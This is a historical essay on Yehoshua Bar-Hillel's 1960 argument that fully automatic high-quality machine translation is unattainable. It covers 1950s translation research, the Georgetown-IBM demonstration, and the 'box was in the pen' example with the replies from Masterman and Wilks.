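# Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 critique of fully automatic high-quality machine translation

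## Bar-Hillel and machine translation research up to 1960

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1915–1975) was an Israeli philosopher and logician, and the first person to hold a full-time post in machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. His 1960 survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, reviewed some twenty research groups and argued that computers could not match a qualified human translator without human help. It became the best-known criticism of early machine translation, and later writers often connect it with the 1966 report of ALPAC, a US government advisory committee.

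### Machine translation in the 1950s

A text is translated from a source language into a target language. The simplest designs of the 1950s used word-by-word translation, in which the machine looked up each source word in a stored dictionary and printed its equivalents in the original order. More ambitious designs also analysed the grammar of the sentence to rearrange the words and discard equivalents that could not fit. American research on machine translation started after Warren Weaver, of the Rockefeller Foundation, circulated a memorandum about it in 1949.

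In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) described two needs for machine translation. One was to relieve a "log jam" in scientific translation, where expert bilinguals were scarce and accuracy mattered. The other was to scan the newspapers and propaganda of actual or potential enemies, where speed mattered more. A year later he estimated that the Korean War alone produced about a million words a day in Chinese, Russian and Korean. Russian soon became the main source language in the United States, for both military and scientific reasons. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote in *Machine Translation* that there was no shortage of English-speaking chemists, but too few of them could read Russian. In the same article he acknowledged money from the Signal Corps, the Air Materiel Command, the Office of Naval Research and the Rockefeller Foundation, which were representative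 of the early work's funders.

The main obstacle was semantic ambiguity, since a word may have several meanings that need different translations. In a German example from the 1953 article, *verschieden* can be translated as "different", "various" or "deceased". Grammar does not help to choose among these, because all three are adjectives, but it does help to tell whether *lieben* is the verb "to love" or a form of the adjective "dear", which have different roles in a sentence.

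A human editor could make the choices that the machine could not. A pre-editor, who has to know the source language, prepares the text before translation, and a post-editor, who has to know the target language, corrects the machine's output.

Bar-Hillel used the term fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) for good translation that needed no human editor. He explained that "100%" quality meant the work of an average qualified translator, who makes mistakes, rather than "some heavenly ideal of perfection", and that he was comparing averages. Pointing out that human translators also err therefore does not answer his critique. By the same standard, one mistranslated sentence does not show that a machine falls short, because its failures must be common or bad enough to pull its average below the human one.

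### A logician at MIT

Bar-Hillel came to translation from the philosophy of language. He wanted to know how far linguists could study a language without considering meaning, and translating with a machine that understands nothing raised the same problem in practice. The Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired him in May 1951. In *Looking back to 1952*, the historian John Hutchins stresses that Bar-Hillel's task was to review the prospects for machine translation (MT) and make recommendations. Bar-Hillel himself wrote in 1964 that he "never wrote a program for MT" and never worked with a group that designed a translating machine.

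In October 1951 Bar-Hillel visited the few American centres then working on machine translation, and by January 1952 he had written the field's first survey. He concluded that high-accuracy, fully automatic translation was "not achievable in the foreseeable future" because nobody had a feasible method by which a machine could eliminate semantic ambiguity. One way would be to give the machine the relative frequencies of all sequences of two words, three words and so on. No linguist had such data, and for German the pairs alone would probably number in the billions. The other way was to build a machine that could learn, which engineers had barely begun to do.

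This did not lead him to advise against the research. He proposed what he called "mixed MT", in which the machine would analyse the grammar and put the words into target-language order, and a post-editor would then choose among the meanings. Bar-Hillel reported that people found this task rather easy, even though a 25-word German sentence with only two English equivalents for each word has 2²⁵, or about 33 million, candidate translations. He explained this by citing Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation, who had found that two words of context on either side reduce a word's ambiguity almost to its minimum. A reader therefore only has to look at the neighbouring words to choose each meaning.

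The experiment's sample came from a hypothetical machine that had already removed every grammatical ambiguity, which no computer of the time could do. Bar-Hillel also assumed that a post-editor need not know the source language. This gave the scheme much of its economic appeal, since bilinguals were scarce. Later practice contradicted this assumption. Hutchins notes that a reviser must be able to check the original to produce good work.

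Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation, which eighteen people attended at MIT in June 1952. In his opening address (Bar-Hillel, 1952, in *Mechanical Translation*), he asked the audience to imagine translating between two languages they did not know, using only word lists and rules. They would produce many versions of each sentence and have no means of choosing between them. He considered completely automatic translation with a single output "practically excluded", even for scientific texts, but told the linguists present that he would not call it impossible in principle. In his view, a sufficiently elaborate dictionary of phrases would yield a unique translation of any unambiguous sentence, but nobody could compile one.

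The 1953 article also held that full automation with high accuracy seemed "out of the question in the near future", since it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learned, or both. Bar-Hillel described three partnerships, pairing the machine with a post-editor, a pre-editor, or a bilingual editor who handled only the difficult cases that remained. He printed the dictionary output for one German sentence about microscopes, which allowed some 50,000 combinations even without counting the prepositions. He invited readers to find the right one and expected most of them to come close. He was convinced that "substantial achievements" would come within a decade at most.

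Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, credits Bar-Hillel with the field's first sober assessments at a time of general enthusiasm. That is fair if "sober" does not mean "hostile". In July 1953 Bar-Hillel returned to Jerusalem, and Victor Yngve took over the work at MIT.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials and now ran Georgetown University's language institute, was a guest at the 1952 conference. He arrived sceptical of machine translation but left wanting to hold a public experiment. IBM agreed to collaborate, and on 7 January 1954 an IBM 701 computer at the company's New York headquarters translated a set of Russian sentences into English in front of journalists.

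Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* gives the fullest account of the demonstration. The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems, endings and some whole words). Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin had selected just over sixty sentences in advance, most of them short statements about organic chemistry, such as one on making starch from potatoes. The dictionary contained only the words these sentences needed.

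Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, together with number codes. When an entry had two equivalents, its code directed the program to a neighbouring entry, and the code there determined which one to use. Reporters liked the example of the stem *ugl-*, which could be "coal" or "angle". The machine printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Russian has two separate words here with different endings, so the program was choosing by spelling, although it appeared to be resolving an ambiguity of meaning.

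The verb *stroyatsya* was a harder case, since it can mean "are constructed" or "line up". To handle this, Garvin gave one code to the words for roads and houses and another to the word for troops. The method works only for nouns that someone has coded beforehand. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins judges that a larger dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, but that the sentences on general topics depended on codes devised for the occasion.

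The next morning the story was on the front page of the *New York Times* and other major papers. Journalists marvelled that the operator who typed in the sentences knew no Russian, and most of them reported the 250 words and six rules. Dostert compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight. He forecast that electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence", and told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

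Hutchins (1997) writes in *First Steps in Mechanical Translation* that the demonstration encouraged US government agencies to support research on a large scale for the next decade. Soviet research began in January 1955, and Bar-Hillel thought that news from New York had probably interested the Soviet government in the subject. The optimism lasted for years. In *The precursors and the pioneers*, Hutchins illustrates it with a book that Emile Delavenay finished in December 1958, a few weeks after Bar-Hillel had completed his second tour of the American laboratories. Delavenay wrote that "the essential has already been accomplished" and, on whether machines would translate poetry, asked "why not?"

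### The size of the field in 1958

By Bar-Hillel's count, he was the only person in the world in June 1952 who spent more than half his time on machine translation. All the part-time work together was equivalent to about three full-time researchers, and spending that year was not much more than 10,000 dollars. He estimated that the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers by the end of 1958 and that spending that year was three million dollars, half of it American.

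These numbers appear in many histories, but they are less certain than they look. Bar-Hillel disclaimed responsibility for the accuracy of his table of research groups and put a question mark beside every pure guess, including the American total of 1.5 million dollars. The table gives budget figures for only three American groups, the National Bureau of Standards, Wayne State University and the University of California, which together account for 105,500 dollars, or about 7 per cent of that total. His estimate of the number of people working on machine translation in the United States also rose, from about 100 in a February 1959 version of the survey to about 150 in the published article, while the spending figure and the world total stayed the same.

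The Soviet figure is even less reliable, because Bar-Hillel had no comparable data for that country. He estimated the equivalent of about 80 full-time workers in the United States and 8 in Britain, which leaves well over a hundred of his total, nearly all of whom must have been in the Soviet Union. One American report put the staff of a single Moscow group at 500, but he suspected a mistake.

Machine translation research had certainly grown, but most of it was still new when Bar-Hillel assessed it. Hutchins points out that by late 1958 hardly any project had been doing full-scale research for more than two years.

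### From the 1959 report to the 1960 article

The survey began as consultancy work. Bar-Hillel visited every major American centre except Seattle in October and early November 1958, and on 13 November he gave an oral report to representatives of government and military agencies. The written version, *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (Bar Hillel, 1959), followed on 15 February 1959. It was addressed to the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the work, and covered only American and British groups. An appendix contained the argument against full automation, which he had also submitted to a conference on information processing in Paris that June. The revised text appeared in 1960 in the first volume of *Advances in Computers*, an annual review, with a new section on the Soviet Union.

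Hutchins remarks that Bar-Hillel had already expressed his view of full automation in the 1951 survey. That is true of his doubt and of the proposed partnership between machine and editor, but his claim was stronger in 1960. In 1951 and 1953 he ruled out FAHQT for the near or foreseeable future because data, storage and learning programs were lacking, and in 1952 he expressly declined to call it impossible in principle. In 1960 he held that it was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His reasoning had also changed. He now argued that human translators often resolve ambiguities using extra-linguistic knowledge, or knowledge of the world, and that nobody knew how to build a machine with such knowledge. He also had several years of actual research to criticise, whereas in 1951 there had been little beyond proposals.

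Hutchins adds that Bar-Hillel did not revise the wording of his criticisms between the report and the article, but this does not quite match the two texts. In 1959 Bar-Hillel announced "a proof of the non-feasibility" of fully automatic high-quality translation. A year later he described his argument more carefully, as amounting to "an almost full-fledged demonstration".

In 1964 Bar-Hillel published *Language and Information*, a collection of his essays that included material from the article. The Philosophie.ch bibliography lists the article's second appendix, on linguistic obstacles to machine translation, among the reprinted pieces.

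## What the 1960 survey found and recommended

Bar-Hillel knew some of the groups in his survey much better than others. During his visits he mostly discussed methods. He asked about staff numbers, qualifications and budgets in a circular letter sent to the American groups on 20 November 1958. In his 1959 report he admitted that not all of them had replied properly and that he had filled the gaps from memory and published reviews.

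A "personal mishap" had kept Bar-Hillel from visiting the Seattle group, one of the largest American machine translation groups. The group published a 600-page account of its work in February 1959, but he had not received it by April, so he relied mainly on a talk from August 1957. He warned that his discussion might be well out of date.

Bar-Hillel depended on English translations for the Soviet groups' work, a few of which contained bad mistakes, and on unpublished reports by Anthony Oettinger, who had visited the main Soviet centres in August 1958. Oettinger also led the Harvard group, which Bar-Hillel was reviewing. Bar-Hillel's limited Russian also affected his judgments of the American groups, because most of them translated from Russian and he could not easily check their output.

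### Georgetown, Harvard and Cambridge

Georgetown University had the largest American group, with four teams working under Dostert. One team, led by Ariadne Lukjanow, claimed that its program translated Russian chemistry texts fully automatically and well. The program went through each sentence once, from left to right. To choose between meanings, it used some 300 "semantical classes" into which the team had sorted all the Russian words in its sample texts.

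Bar-Hillel saw only two ways to test such a claim. An outside agency could choose a large and varied set of chemical texts, have the machine translate them, and compare the results with a qualified translator's. Alternatively, Lukjanow could publish the whole program so that others could look for sentences it would get wrong. Neither had happened. For a recent demonstration, the team had prepared the program for the vocabulary and sentence structures of most of the texts. For one text it had prepared only the vocabulary, and that output was far from high quality. It was sometimes ungrammatical and contained one or two serious errors. Bar-Hillel had not attended, and relied for this assessment on someone who had compared the output with the Russian.

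In April 1959 Lukjanow told the American Chemical Society that the machine had translated a random article without any preparation, and that this proved machine translation was "an accomplished fact". Bar-Hillel read about the talk in a newspaper and remarked that it would be interesting to see the full report. It was fair to ask for evidence, but he had already decided without it that Lukjanow's claim was "definitely false", because he believed that no classification could remove all ambiguity. His argument about the box and the pen made the same point.

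In the 1959 report he had even promised that, within a week of receiving the program's details, he would find a Russian chemical sentence it would not translate correctly. One such sentence would have refuted a claim that the program was always accurate, but by his own standard of comparing averages, the trial on outside texts was the better test.

Oettinger's group at Harvard made no such claims. It had spent years on word-by-word translation from Russian, and Bar-Hillel took its figures from a doctoral thesis that V. E. Giuliano had submitted in January 1959. The program produced about 17 words a minute on a UNIVAC I computer and 25 on a UNIVAC II, four to six times as fast as an expert translator. However, time on the UNIVAC II cost 100 times as much as a translator's time, so each word cost about 17 to 25 times as much as human translation. The lower ratio is more reliable because it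 uses both the price and the speed of the UNIVAC II. Human translation from Russian cost one to three cents a word in the United States, so at that ratio the machine's rough output would have cost something like 17 to 50 cents a word.

Giuliano expected most of this gap to close. A newer computer with a large photographic disc store could run 20 to 40 times faster, after about three programmer-years of rewriting and much other development. Word-by-word output would then cost only slightly more than a finished human translation.

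Editing was the more serious difficulty, because turning the output into a passable translation would probably cost almost as much as translating the text from scratch. Even free computer time would therefore have saved little. Bar-Hillel doubted that any unsubsidised translation service would use an automatic dictionary as its only machine aid within the next five years or so. He made an exception for cases such as military operations, where speed might matter more than quality and translators might be unavailable at any price. He also thought the question rather academic, because the same computer could run a program that did better than word-by-word translation.

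The Cambridge Language Research Unit, under Margaret Masterman, was more speculative. Bar-Hillel thought its most important idea was the interlingua, an intermediate language through which all translation passes. He sympathised with the idea, having thought of it himself in his first week on the subject, but he considered the usual argument for it a fallacy.

That argument was about economy. Translating between ten languages in every direction takes 10 × 9 = 90 programs. With an interlingua it takes 20, one into the interlingua and one out of it for each language. Bar-Hillel replied, crediting a 1958 book by Andrew Booth and two associates in London, that one of the ten languages could serve as the intermediate language. If everything passes through Russian, each of the other nine languages needs one program into Russian and one out of it, for a total of 18. The saving therefore doesn't require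 an invented language. One Moscow group wanted to use Russian in this way, and he thought this was probably the only version of the idea that deserved serious consideration. Nobody had properly tested how much quality a translation loses by passing through a third language.

A subtler argument for an interlingua was that the machine could analyse each source text once for all target languages. The German *schreibt* is the third person singular of "to write" whether the machine is translating into English ("writes") or French (*écrit*). Bar-Hillel objected that the best grammatical categories for translating into English may not be the best for French. He argued that an analysis detailed enough for every target language would take as much work as all the separate analyses together. His own example shows that the separate analyses would overlap a good deal, but this does not favour the interlingua,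 since a team that builds programs for one language pair at a time can also reuse its earlier work.

In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) illustrated the argument for an intermediate language with numbers. If each program takes 100 man-years, 90 direct programs take 9,000, while 18 programs using an intermediate language take 1,800, or 3,600 if the team spends twice as long on each to protect quality. He replied that the second and third programs would take much less work than the first. A direct system could also start work after 100 man-years, while a system with an intermediate language would need two programs, or 400 man-years, for its first pair. He called the figures "utterly arbitrary" and conceded that the 90 programs might still take longer in total. The 400 is also too high for some pairs, since Russian to English needs only one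 program if Russian is the intermediate language.

Overall, Bar-Hillel saw no evidence that any of the Cambridge group's ideas would lead to effective new methods. This included its proposal to replace or supplement the dictionary with a thesaurus, although he admitted that he still did not understand the proposal after many hours of discussion and declined to assess it.

The group at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, distrusted existing grammars and dictionaries. Its researchers analysed Russian texts in samples of about 30,000 words, deriving a dictionary and rules from one sample, then testing them on the next and revising them. Bar-Hillel considered this wasteful because the existing grammars already drew on far more text. He also thought that linguists, like physicists, should test freely invented rules against the hardest counterexamples they can devise. A report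 that he attributed to Kenneth Harper, a RAND consultant, dismissed counterexamples that did not occur in actual texts. The later success of systems trained on large corpora is evidence against Bar-Hillel's low opinion of statistics, though at RAND people rather than machines derived the rules.

### The obstacle in syntax

Bar-Hillel was just as critical of his own earlier work. In 1953 he had published a method for finding the grammatical structure of a sentence by machine. In the survey's second appendix, he explained why he no longer expected the method to work for all sentences.

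The method gives each word one or more categories. Two of them are basic: `n` for a nominal (a noun or a phrase that acts like one) and `s` for a sentence. The others describe what a word combines with. "Slept" is `n\s`, because it takes a nominal on its left and forms a sentence. "Little" is `n/n`, because it takes a nominal on its right and forms a longer nominal. "Soundly" is `(n\s)\(n\s)`, because it takes a verb such as "slept" on its left and forms an expression of the same kind. The machine then applies two cancellation rules to neighbouring categories, where α and β stand for any category:

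- `α, α\β → β`
- `α/β, β → α`

"Little John slept soundly" takes three cancellations.

| Step | Remaining categories | Words combined |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `n/n, n, n\s, (n\s)\(n\s)` | none |
| 1 | `n, n\s, (n\s)\(n\s)` | "Little" and "John" |
| 2 | `n, n\s` | "slept" and "soundly" |
| 3 | `s` | "Little John" and "slept soundly" |

Since only `s` remains, the words form a sentence, and the steps show its structure. If the machine starts by combining "John" and "slept", it gets `n/n, s, (n\s)\(n\s)`, and nothing more cancels, so it has to try every possible order.

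The number of possibilities grows quickly because most words belong to several categories. For "Paul thought that John slept soundly", even a short list of categories gave 36 different starting lines. Four analyses resulted in a sentence, and Bar-Hillel found two of them highly doubtful as English. He feared that with a realistic list, a 30-word sentence might require trillions of operations.

The method also fails on some ordinary sentences because it can only combine adjacent words or phrases. In "He looked up the table", "up" can combine with "looked" to form a verb that takes an object. In "He looked it up", the two words belong together in the same way, but "it" separates them, so the categories do not cancel to `s`.

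Bar-Hillel at first hoped to solve such problems with more categories and rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky convinced him that the underlying model, which divides every sentence into adjacent parts, was at fault. In Chomsky's account, this model works only for a core of simple sentences, and transformations produce the rest by joining, rearranging or shortening them. For example, "Paul thought John slept soundly" comes roughly from "Paul thought this" and "John slept soundly", with another transformation dropping "that". A machine would have to work backwards from the finished sentence to the simple ones. Nobody had yet written a reasonably complete transformational grammar of any language, let alone a procedure for running one in reverse.

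This was a large unsolved problem, but Bar-Hillel did not claim it proved that machines could never analyse syntax. He saw some hope because he thought languages were probably more alike in their simple sentences than in their complex ones. If so, a machine might translate the simple sentences almost word by word and then apply matching transformations.

A proof by Gaifman, which Bar-Hillel reported in his 1962 lectures, strengthened the link with Chomsky's work. It showed that cancellation grammars can describe exactly the same languages as Chomsky's context-free grammars, whose rules apply to a symbol regardless of what surrounds it.

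Bar-Hillel also reported that one of the best programs of the time, running on one of the best computers, had taken twelve minutes to analyse a 35-word sentence, at a cost of about 100 dollars. He added that an improved version needed only about a minute, which suggests that speed was not the lasting problem. But the program still produced several analyses of the sentence, and an editor or another program had to choose between them.

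### Giving up quality or full automation

By 1960 most groups had accepted, some very reluctantly, that FAHQT was out of reach for the near future. Harry Josselson led a group in Detroit that the survey found too new to have achieved anything noteworthy. Josselson (1971) wrote that FAHQT was generally acknowledged to be "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible", and credited Bar-Hillel with pointing this out first.

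Bar-Hillel thought researchers had two reasonable options. They could keep fully automatic high-quality translation as a distant ideal for what they might learn about language, as the MIT group did. Or they could aim for something useful soon, which meant giving up either quality or full automation. He thought trying to do both at once would waste effort and money.

Bar-Hillel agreed that rough translations were good enough for many purposes, but did not believe that scientists would accept less than the existing average standard. He wanted machines and human editors to share the work of translating for scientists, with cost determining how it was divided. Some tasks that were trivial for a person were difficult for a computer. For example, a typist who knew very little Russian could mark which full stops ended a sentence, while a program might need a complex and costly routine to do this.

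Many groups preferred another compromise, in which the machine would always print a single, smooth translation and they would accept that it was sometimes wrong. "95%" had become a slogan for this, though nobody meant the number literally. The machine could print the most frequent equivalent of each word it had failed to resolve, or use rules of grammar and meaning that held only most of the time.

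Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous because smooth, grammatical output gives the reader few signs of where the errors are. He preferred a machine that printed several renderings, or even an ungrammatical text, whenever it could not determine the correct translation. He thought the editor should be able to trust a single grammatical sentence from the machine about as much as one from a human translator.

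In the survey's third appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) applied the same reasoning to idioglossaries, which are bilingual dictionaries limited to one technical field so that most words have a single rendering. If a Russian word has the same meaning in almost every chemistry paper, the machine will also use that meaning in the exceptional paper where it is wrong, and the editor may not correct it because the sentence still makes sense.

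Bar-Hillel had no experiments to show how often editors missed such errors. An editor who cannot read the original is most likely to miss them, and he hoped such an editor would eventually be enough. His alternative of offering several renderings also had a drawback, since an editor with too many choices becomes slow or confused. He recognised this and wanted research on how many renderings to show.

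In the same appendix, Bar-Hillel warned against judging progress by the number of possible translations a program had eliminated. A 20-word Russian sentence might start with a few tens of thousands of combinations. Suppose a program settles all but four words, each of which still has three renderings. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions, so the program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the combinations. But by Bar-Hillel's assumptions, seven or eight of the words had only one rendering to begin with, so four of the twelve or thirteen ambiguous words, about a third, remain unresolved.

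Bar-Hillel doubted that programs could do even this well. He estimated that no existing method could get below five or six ambiguous words per sentence without seriously endangering quality. With three renderings for each word, that would leave 243 or 729 versions of the sentence. He said he was stating this estimate "rather dogmatically", and he gave no counts to support it.

He called the mistake the "80% fallacy", a phrase from a 1955 paper by William Bull and two colleagues. People assume that if 80 per cent of a job is done, the rest will take a quarter of the effort already spent. Bar-Hillel argued that in translation, researchers resolve the easy ambiguities first, so the last 20 per cent would take many times that effort, and a few per cent would remain out of reach. The number of combinations is a poor guide to how hard it is to choose among them, as his German sentence about microscopes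 had already suggested.

### Forecasts and recommendations

Bar-Hillel was still optimistic about partly automatic translation. He expected translation centres to open within three to five years if the groups pooled their knowledge and divided the work. After a short period of subsidy, the centres would make considerable use of computers at competitive cost and save a good deal of bilingual labour. Later they might not need bilingual editors, though high-quality work would still require an editor who knew one of the languages.

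Bar-Hillel thought it unlikely that the cost of editing would soon fall below half the cost of human translation. Typists also had to copy each Russian text into a form that the computer could read, at an estimated quarter to half a cent a word. Where human translation cost one cent a word, editing would take half a cent and typing could use up the rest, leaving nothing for the computer. The scheme looked much better where human translation cost three cents a word.

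Bar-Hillel considered a machine that read print necessary because it might reduce the cost of typing from half a cent to a twentieth of a cent. But by the best estimates he knew of, a reliable one was about five years away, at the far end of his own forecast for the centres. He also admitted that his confidence in a commercially successful combination of machine and editor was "somewhat irrational", because so many of the factors had not been properly evaluated. By 1962 he was gloomier, and reported that no machine aid to translation had yet proved economic.

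In the 1959 report, Bar-Hillel estimated that at least half of the current American research effort was wasted on repeating known results or old failures, though he conceded that this would be extremely difficult to document. He proposed month-long seminars for the summer of 1959, at which leading members of the research groups would compare methods and check each other's claims on a computer. He also wanted universities to offer a one-year course for future researchers, programmers and post-editors. In the published article, he kept the complaint about duplication but left out these proposals.

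In both versions, Bar-Hillel recommended separating basic linguistics from machine translation. He valued the basic research highly and wanted agencies to fund it for its own sake, without the pretence that it would soon improve translation. He did not think practical programs needed much linguistic sophistication at that stage. His example was Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards, a mathematician and native Russian speaker who knew very little modern linguistics. Her program was unfinished, but he expected it to achieve much of what was possible in one of the most economical ways he had seen.

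## The argument from "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel based his case against full automation on a children's story of four sentences, not on the faults of any research group. The story appears in the survey's third appendix. A boy called Little John looks for his toy box and eventually finds it. The third sentence, "The box was in the pen", is the test sentence, and the fourth adds only that John was happy.

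For simplicity, Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing implement and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French has to choose between them, because the first is *plume* and the second is *parc*. Anyone who knows English well enough immediately takes it to mean the playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do this, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

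### Context and knowledge

Many researchers expected the neighbouring words to show which meaning was intended in such cases, an idea that came from Weaver's 1949 memorandum. Weaver held that a reader who can see enough words on either side of a word can decide its meaning without any doubt. In the extreme case, someone who has read a whole book will know what its middle word means, provided the book is written well enough to communicate. The practical question was how few words would be enough, and Kaplan's experiment suggested that two on either side nearly were.

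Bar-Hillel accepted that Weaver's claim was true of intelligent readers, but objected that Weaver and almost every later author on machine translation had assumed it was also true of computers. Kaplan's result has the same limit, because the people who chose the meanings used their own knowledge as well as the few words they saw.

A reader of the story knows that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. None of the four sentences gives any sizes, and the dictionaries and programs of the time didn't include them either. In Bar-Hillel's account, the reader concludes only that the writer "almost certainly" means a playpen, because a box might be inside a writing pen in a fairy tale or a dream.

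When Bar-Hillel presented this argument to colleagues, they first asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called this idea "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these further facts instead of storing each one.

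Bar-Hillel's example of the chairs is a poor argument against an encyclopedia, because a computer can store the number eight and compare it with any other number without needing infinite storage. He conceded that a machine might be able to make such inferences. The harder problem is deciding which inferences are relevant. A reader of the story compares the sizes of boxes and pens and ignores their colours and prices. Bar-Hillel wrote that there was "no serious proposal" for a machine that would make such inferences in the same circumstances as a person. This described research in 1960 and did not prove such a machine impossible.

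### The inkstand and the question of frequency

Bar-Hillel used another pair of sentences against thesaurus methods, which the Cambridge group favoured. A thesaurus groups words by subject, and a program can use it to pick the meaning that belongs to the same group as the neighbouring words. In "The pen was in the inkstand", "inkstand" suggests writing, so the program correctly chooses *plume*. In "The inkstand was in the pen", it finds the same words and chooses *plume* again, which is now wrong. The example defeats any method that looks only at which words occur together, but not one that also considers which object is inside the other.

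Bar-Hillel admitted he had "no idea how often" sentences of this kind occur. He was willing to assume they were rare in some scientific texts and that a whole article might contain none. But he thought even occasional cases would force a translation service to employ a post-editor if it wanted to match a qualified translator.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Bar-Hillel's own standard was to compare averages, and by that standard a machine could get rare sentences wrong and still match a translator. He wrote in the survey's conclusion that translators are "often" obliged to use extra-linguistic knowledge, but he gave no count there either.

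### The strong claim and the weak claim

Bar-Hillel used the story to support both a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim was that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning and that FAHQT was unattainable "altogether". The weak claim was that nobody knew how to achieve FAHQT, so it would not come in the foreseeable future. In the survey's appendix, a few paragraphs after ruling out every imaginable program, he wrote that he hoped he had shown FAHQT to be "out of the question for the foreseeable future". In the conclusion he wrote that "at present" there was no known way to build machines with the necessary knowledge, or to write programs that would use it intelligently.

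The difference matters most for machines that learn. At the end of his conclusion, Bar-Hillel said he had left aside speculation about a breakthrough from learning machines. Yet in his review of the MIT group, he wrote that he did not believe machines would ever consistently produce high-quality translations unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense". When discussing Ida Rhodes's program, he wrote that "if and when" learning machines translated with the help of general advice instead of fully written-out instructions, researchers would probably want to give them the kind of advice that human translators receive in training.

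An earlier version of the appendix, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), similarly listed "machines that will learn to translate" among basic problems that deserved research. In it, Bar-Hillel challenged the experts to show him where he was wrong, and suggested that if they could not, they should stop talking about full automation.

These remarks fit the strong claim only if "program" means a set of rules that people have written out in full. Even on that reading, the argument supports only the weak claim. The story shows that vocabulary and grammar are not enough to translate some ordinary sentences. The rest of the argument depends on nobody having a method for supplying and using the missing knowledge. The challenge to produce one was unanswered in 1959, but that could not rule out an answer later.

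### Masterman's reply

Masterman, of the Cambridge group, replied to the 1959 version within a few months in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959). She noted that the selection committee of the Paris conference had rejected Bar-Hillel's paper. She defended "Fully-Automatised Reasonably Idiomatic Machine Translation", a lower target than FAHQT. Even if she was right that this target was feasible, it would not follow that a machine could match a qualified translator.

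Masterman considered "The box was in the pen" a trick sentence that Bar-Hillel had made by reversing the ordinary "The pen is in the box". She reported that English speakers did not understand it when they heard it. She thought a fair counterexample had to come from a real text, include at least a page of context, and be translatable by humans. Human translators also fail on some simple sentences, and she invited readers to try translating "he shot the wrong woman" into French.

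Her demand for real texts was reasonable, since Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like his occurred. Her report about English speakers is less damaging to his argument, because he had claimed only that people understand the sentence as part of the story. She offered the first paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War* as a better challenge, and believed that no existing program could handle its unusual word order and omissions.

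Masterman also disagreed with Bar-Hillel about language in general. Drawing on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, she saw a language as a collection of contexts in which people use words. People can understand a new kind of sentence if more familiar ones have prepared them for it. She therefore wrote a longer context for the story, as a lecture by a pompous child psychiatrist. In this version, John's mother is afraid of tripping over his box while she carries hot food, so she puts the box "in the play-pen" and some other toys "in the pen". John later fills the pen with a lamp, an inkstand, cushions and his mother's apron.

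She suggested that a program could search this passage for its most frequent words and phrases, which would include "play-pen" and "in the pen". The program would use a thesaurus to determine the meaning of "in the pen" where it first occurred, then use that meaning throughout the text. This gives the right translation for both the box and the inkstand.

But Masterman's procedure works because her text mentions a play-pen. Readers understand Bar-Hillel's story even though it does not mention one. The procedure also depends on getting the first occurrence of "pen" right, and it would mistranslate a later remark about the ink in a writing pen. Masterman herself called the steps a guess. Her reply does show that a longer text may contain information that a four-sentence story leaves readers to supply, which makes the story a harder test than many real documents.

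### Wilks's reply

Yorick Wilks, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Essex, agreed with Bar-Hillel that a translating machine needs knowledge of the world, but argued in *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence* (1979) that it could work with much less than an encyclopedia.

Wilks had built a system that translated English into French. For each meaning of a word, it had a formula listing the kinds of things that normally go with that meaning. For example, the formula for "drink" specified an animate subject and a liquid object. Wilks called these conditions "preferences" because the system could accept a sentence that broke them, such as "My car drinks gasoline", if the sentence had no better reading. When several readings were possible, the system chose the one that satisfied the most preferences.

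He then worked through the example of the box. The system would first infer from "in the pen" that the pen contains the box. In its formulas, playpens normally contain children and writing pens normally contain liquid. The system classifies boxes and children, but not liquids, as physical objects, so it chooses the playpen because a box better matches its usual contents. It would also choose the playpen for an inkstand, an example that a simple thesaurus gets wrong.

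Wilks rejected the more obvious solution of giving objects a size on a scale, with writing pens at 2, boxes at 4 and playpens at 5, because he considered it ad hoc. However, the box cannot be in a writing pen because it is too big, and his method ignores size. Given "The spring was in the pen", the same rule would favour a playpen because a spring is also a physical object. A programmer could add springs to the usual contents of writing pens, then ink cartridges, and so on, but Bar-Hillel expected this kind of repair to fail on the next example. Wilks also admitted that systems like his might interpret "Time flies like an arrow" as an instruction to time some flies.

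His general point about the amount of knowledge required is more persuasive. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had proposed in 1975 that machines use "frames", detailed descriptions of typical situations such as a children's birthday party. Wilks replied with a story about a puberty rite in an imaginary culture, in which the boy's mother touches his arm and the crowd draws back in horror. Readers know nothing about this rite, but they understand that she has done something wrong. Wilks thought they needed only a general rule that people show alarm when someone has behaved badly.

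Wilks also questioned the complaint that such solutions are ad hoc. Another of Bar-Hillel's examples was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", in which a reader has to decide whether the protons are slow too. If a programmer stored the relevant fact, Bar-Hillel might object that this was cheating. Wilks asked how Bar-Hillel could know that people do not store the fact in the same way.

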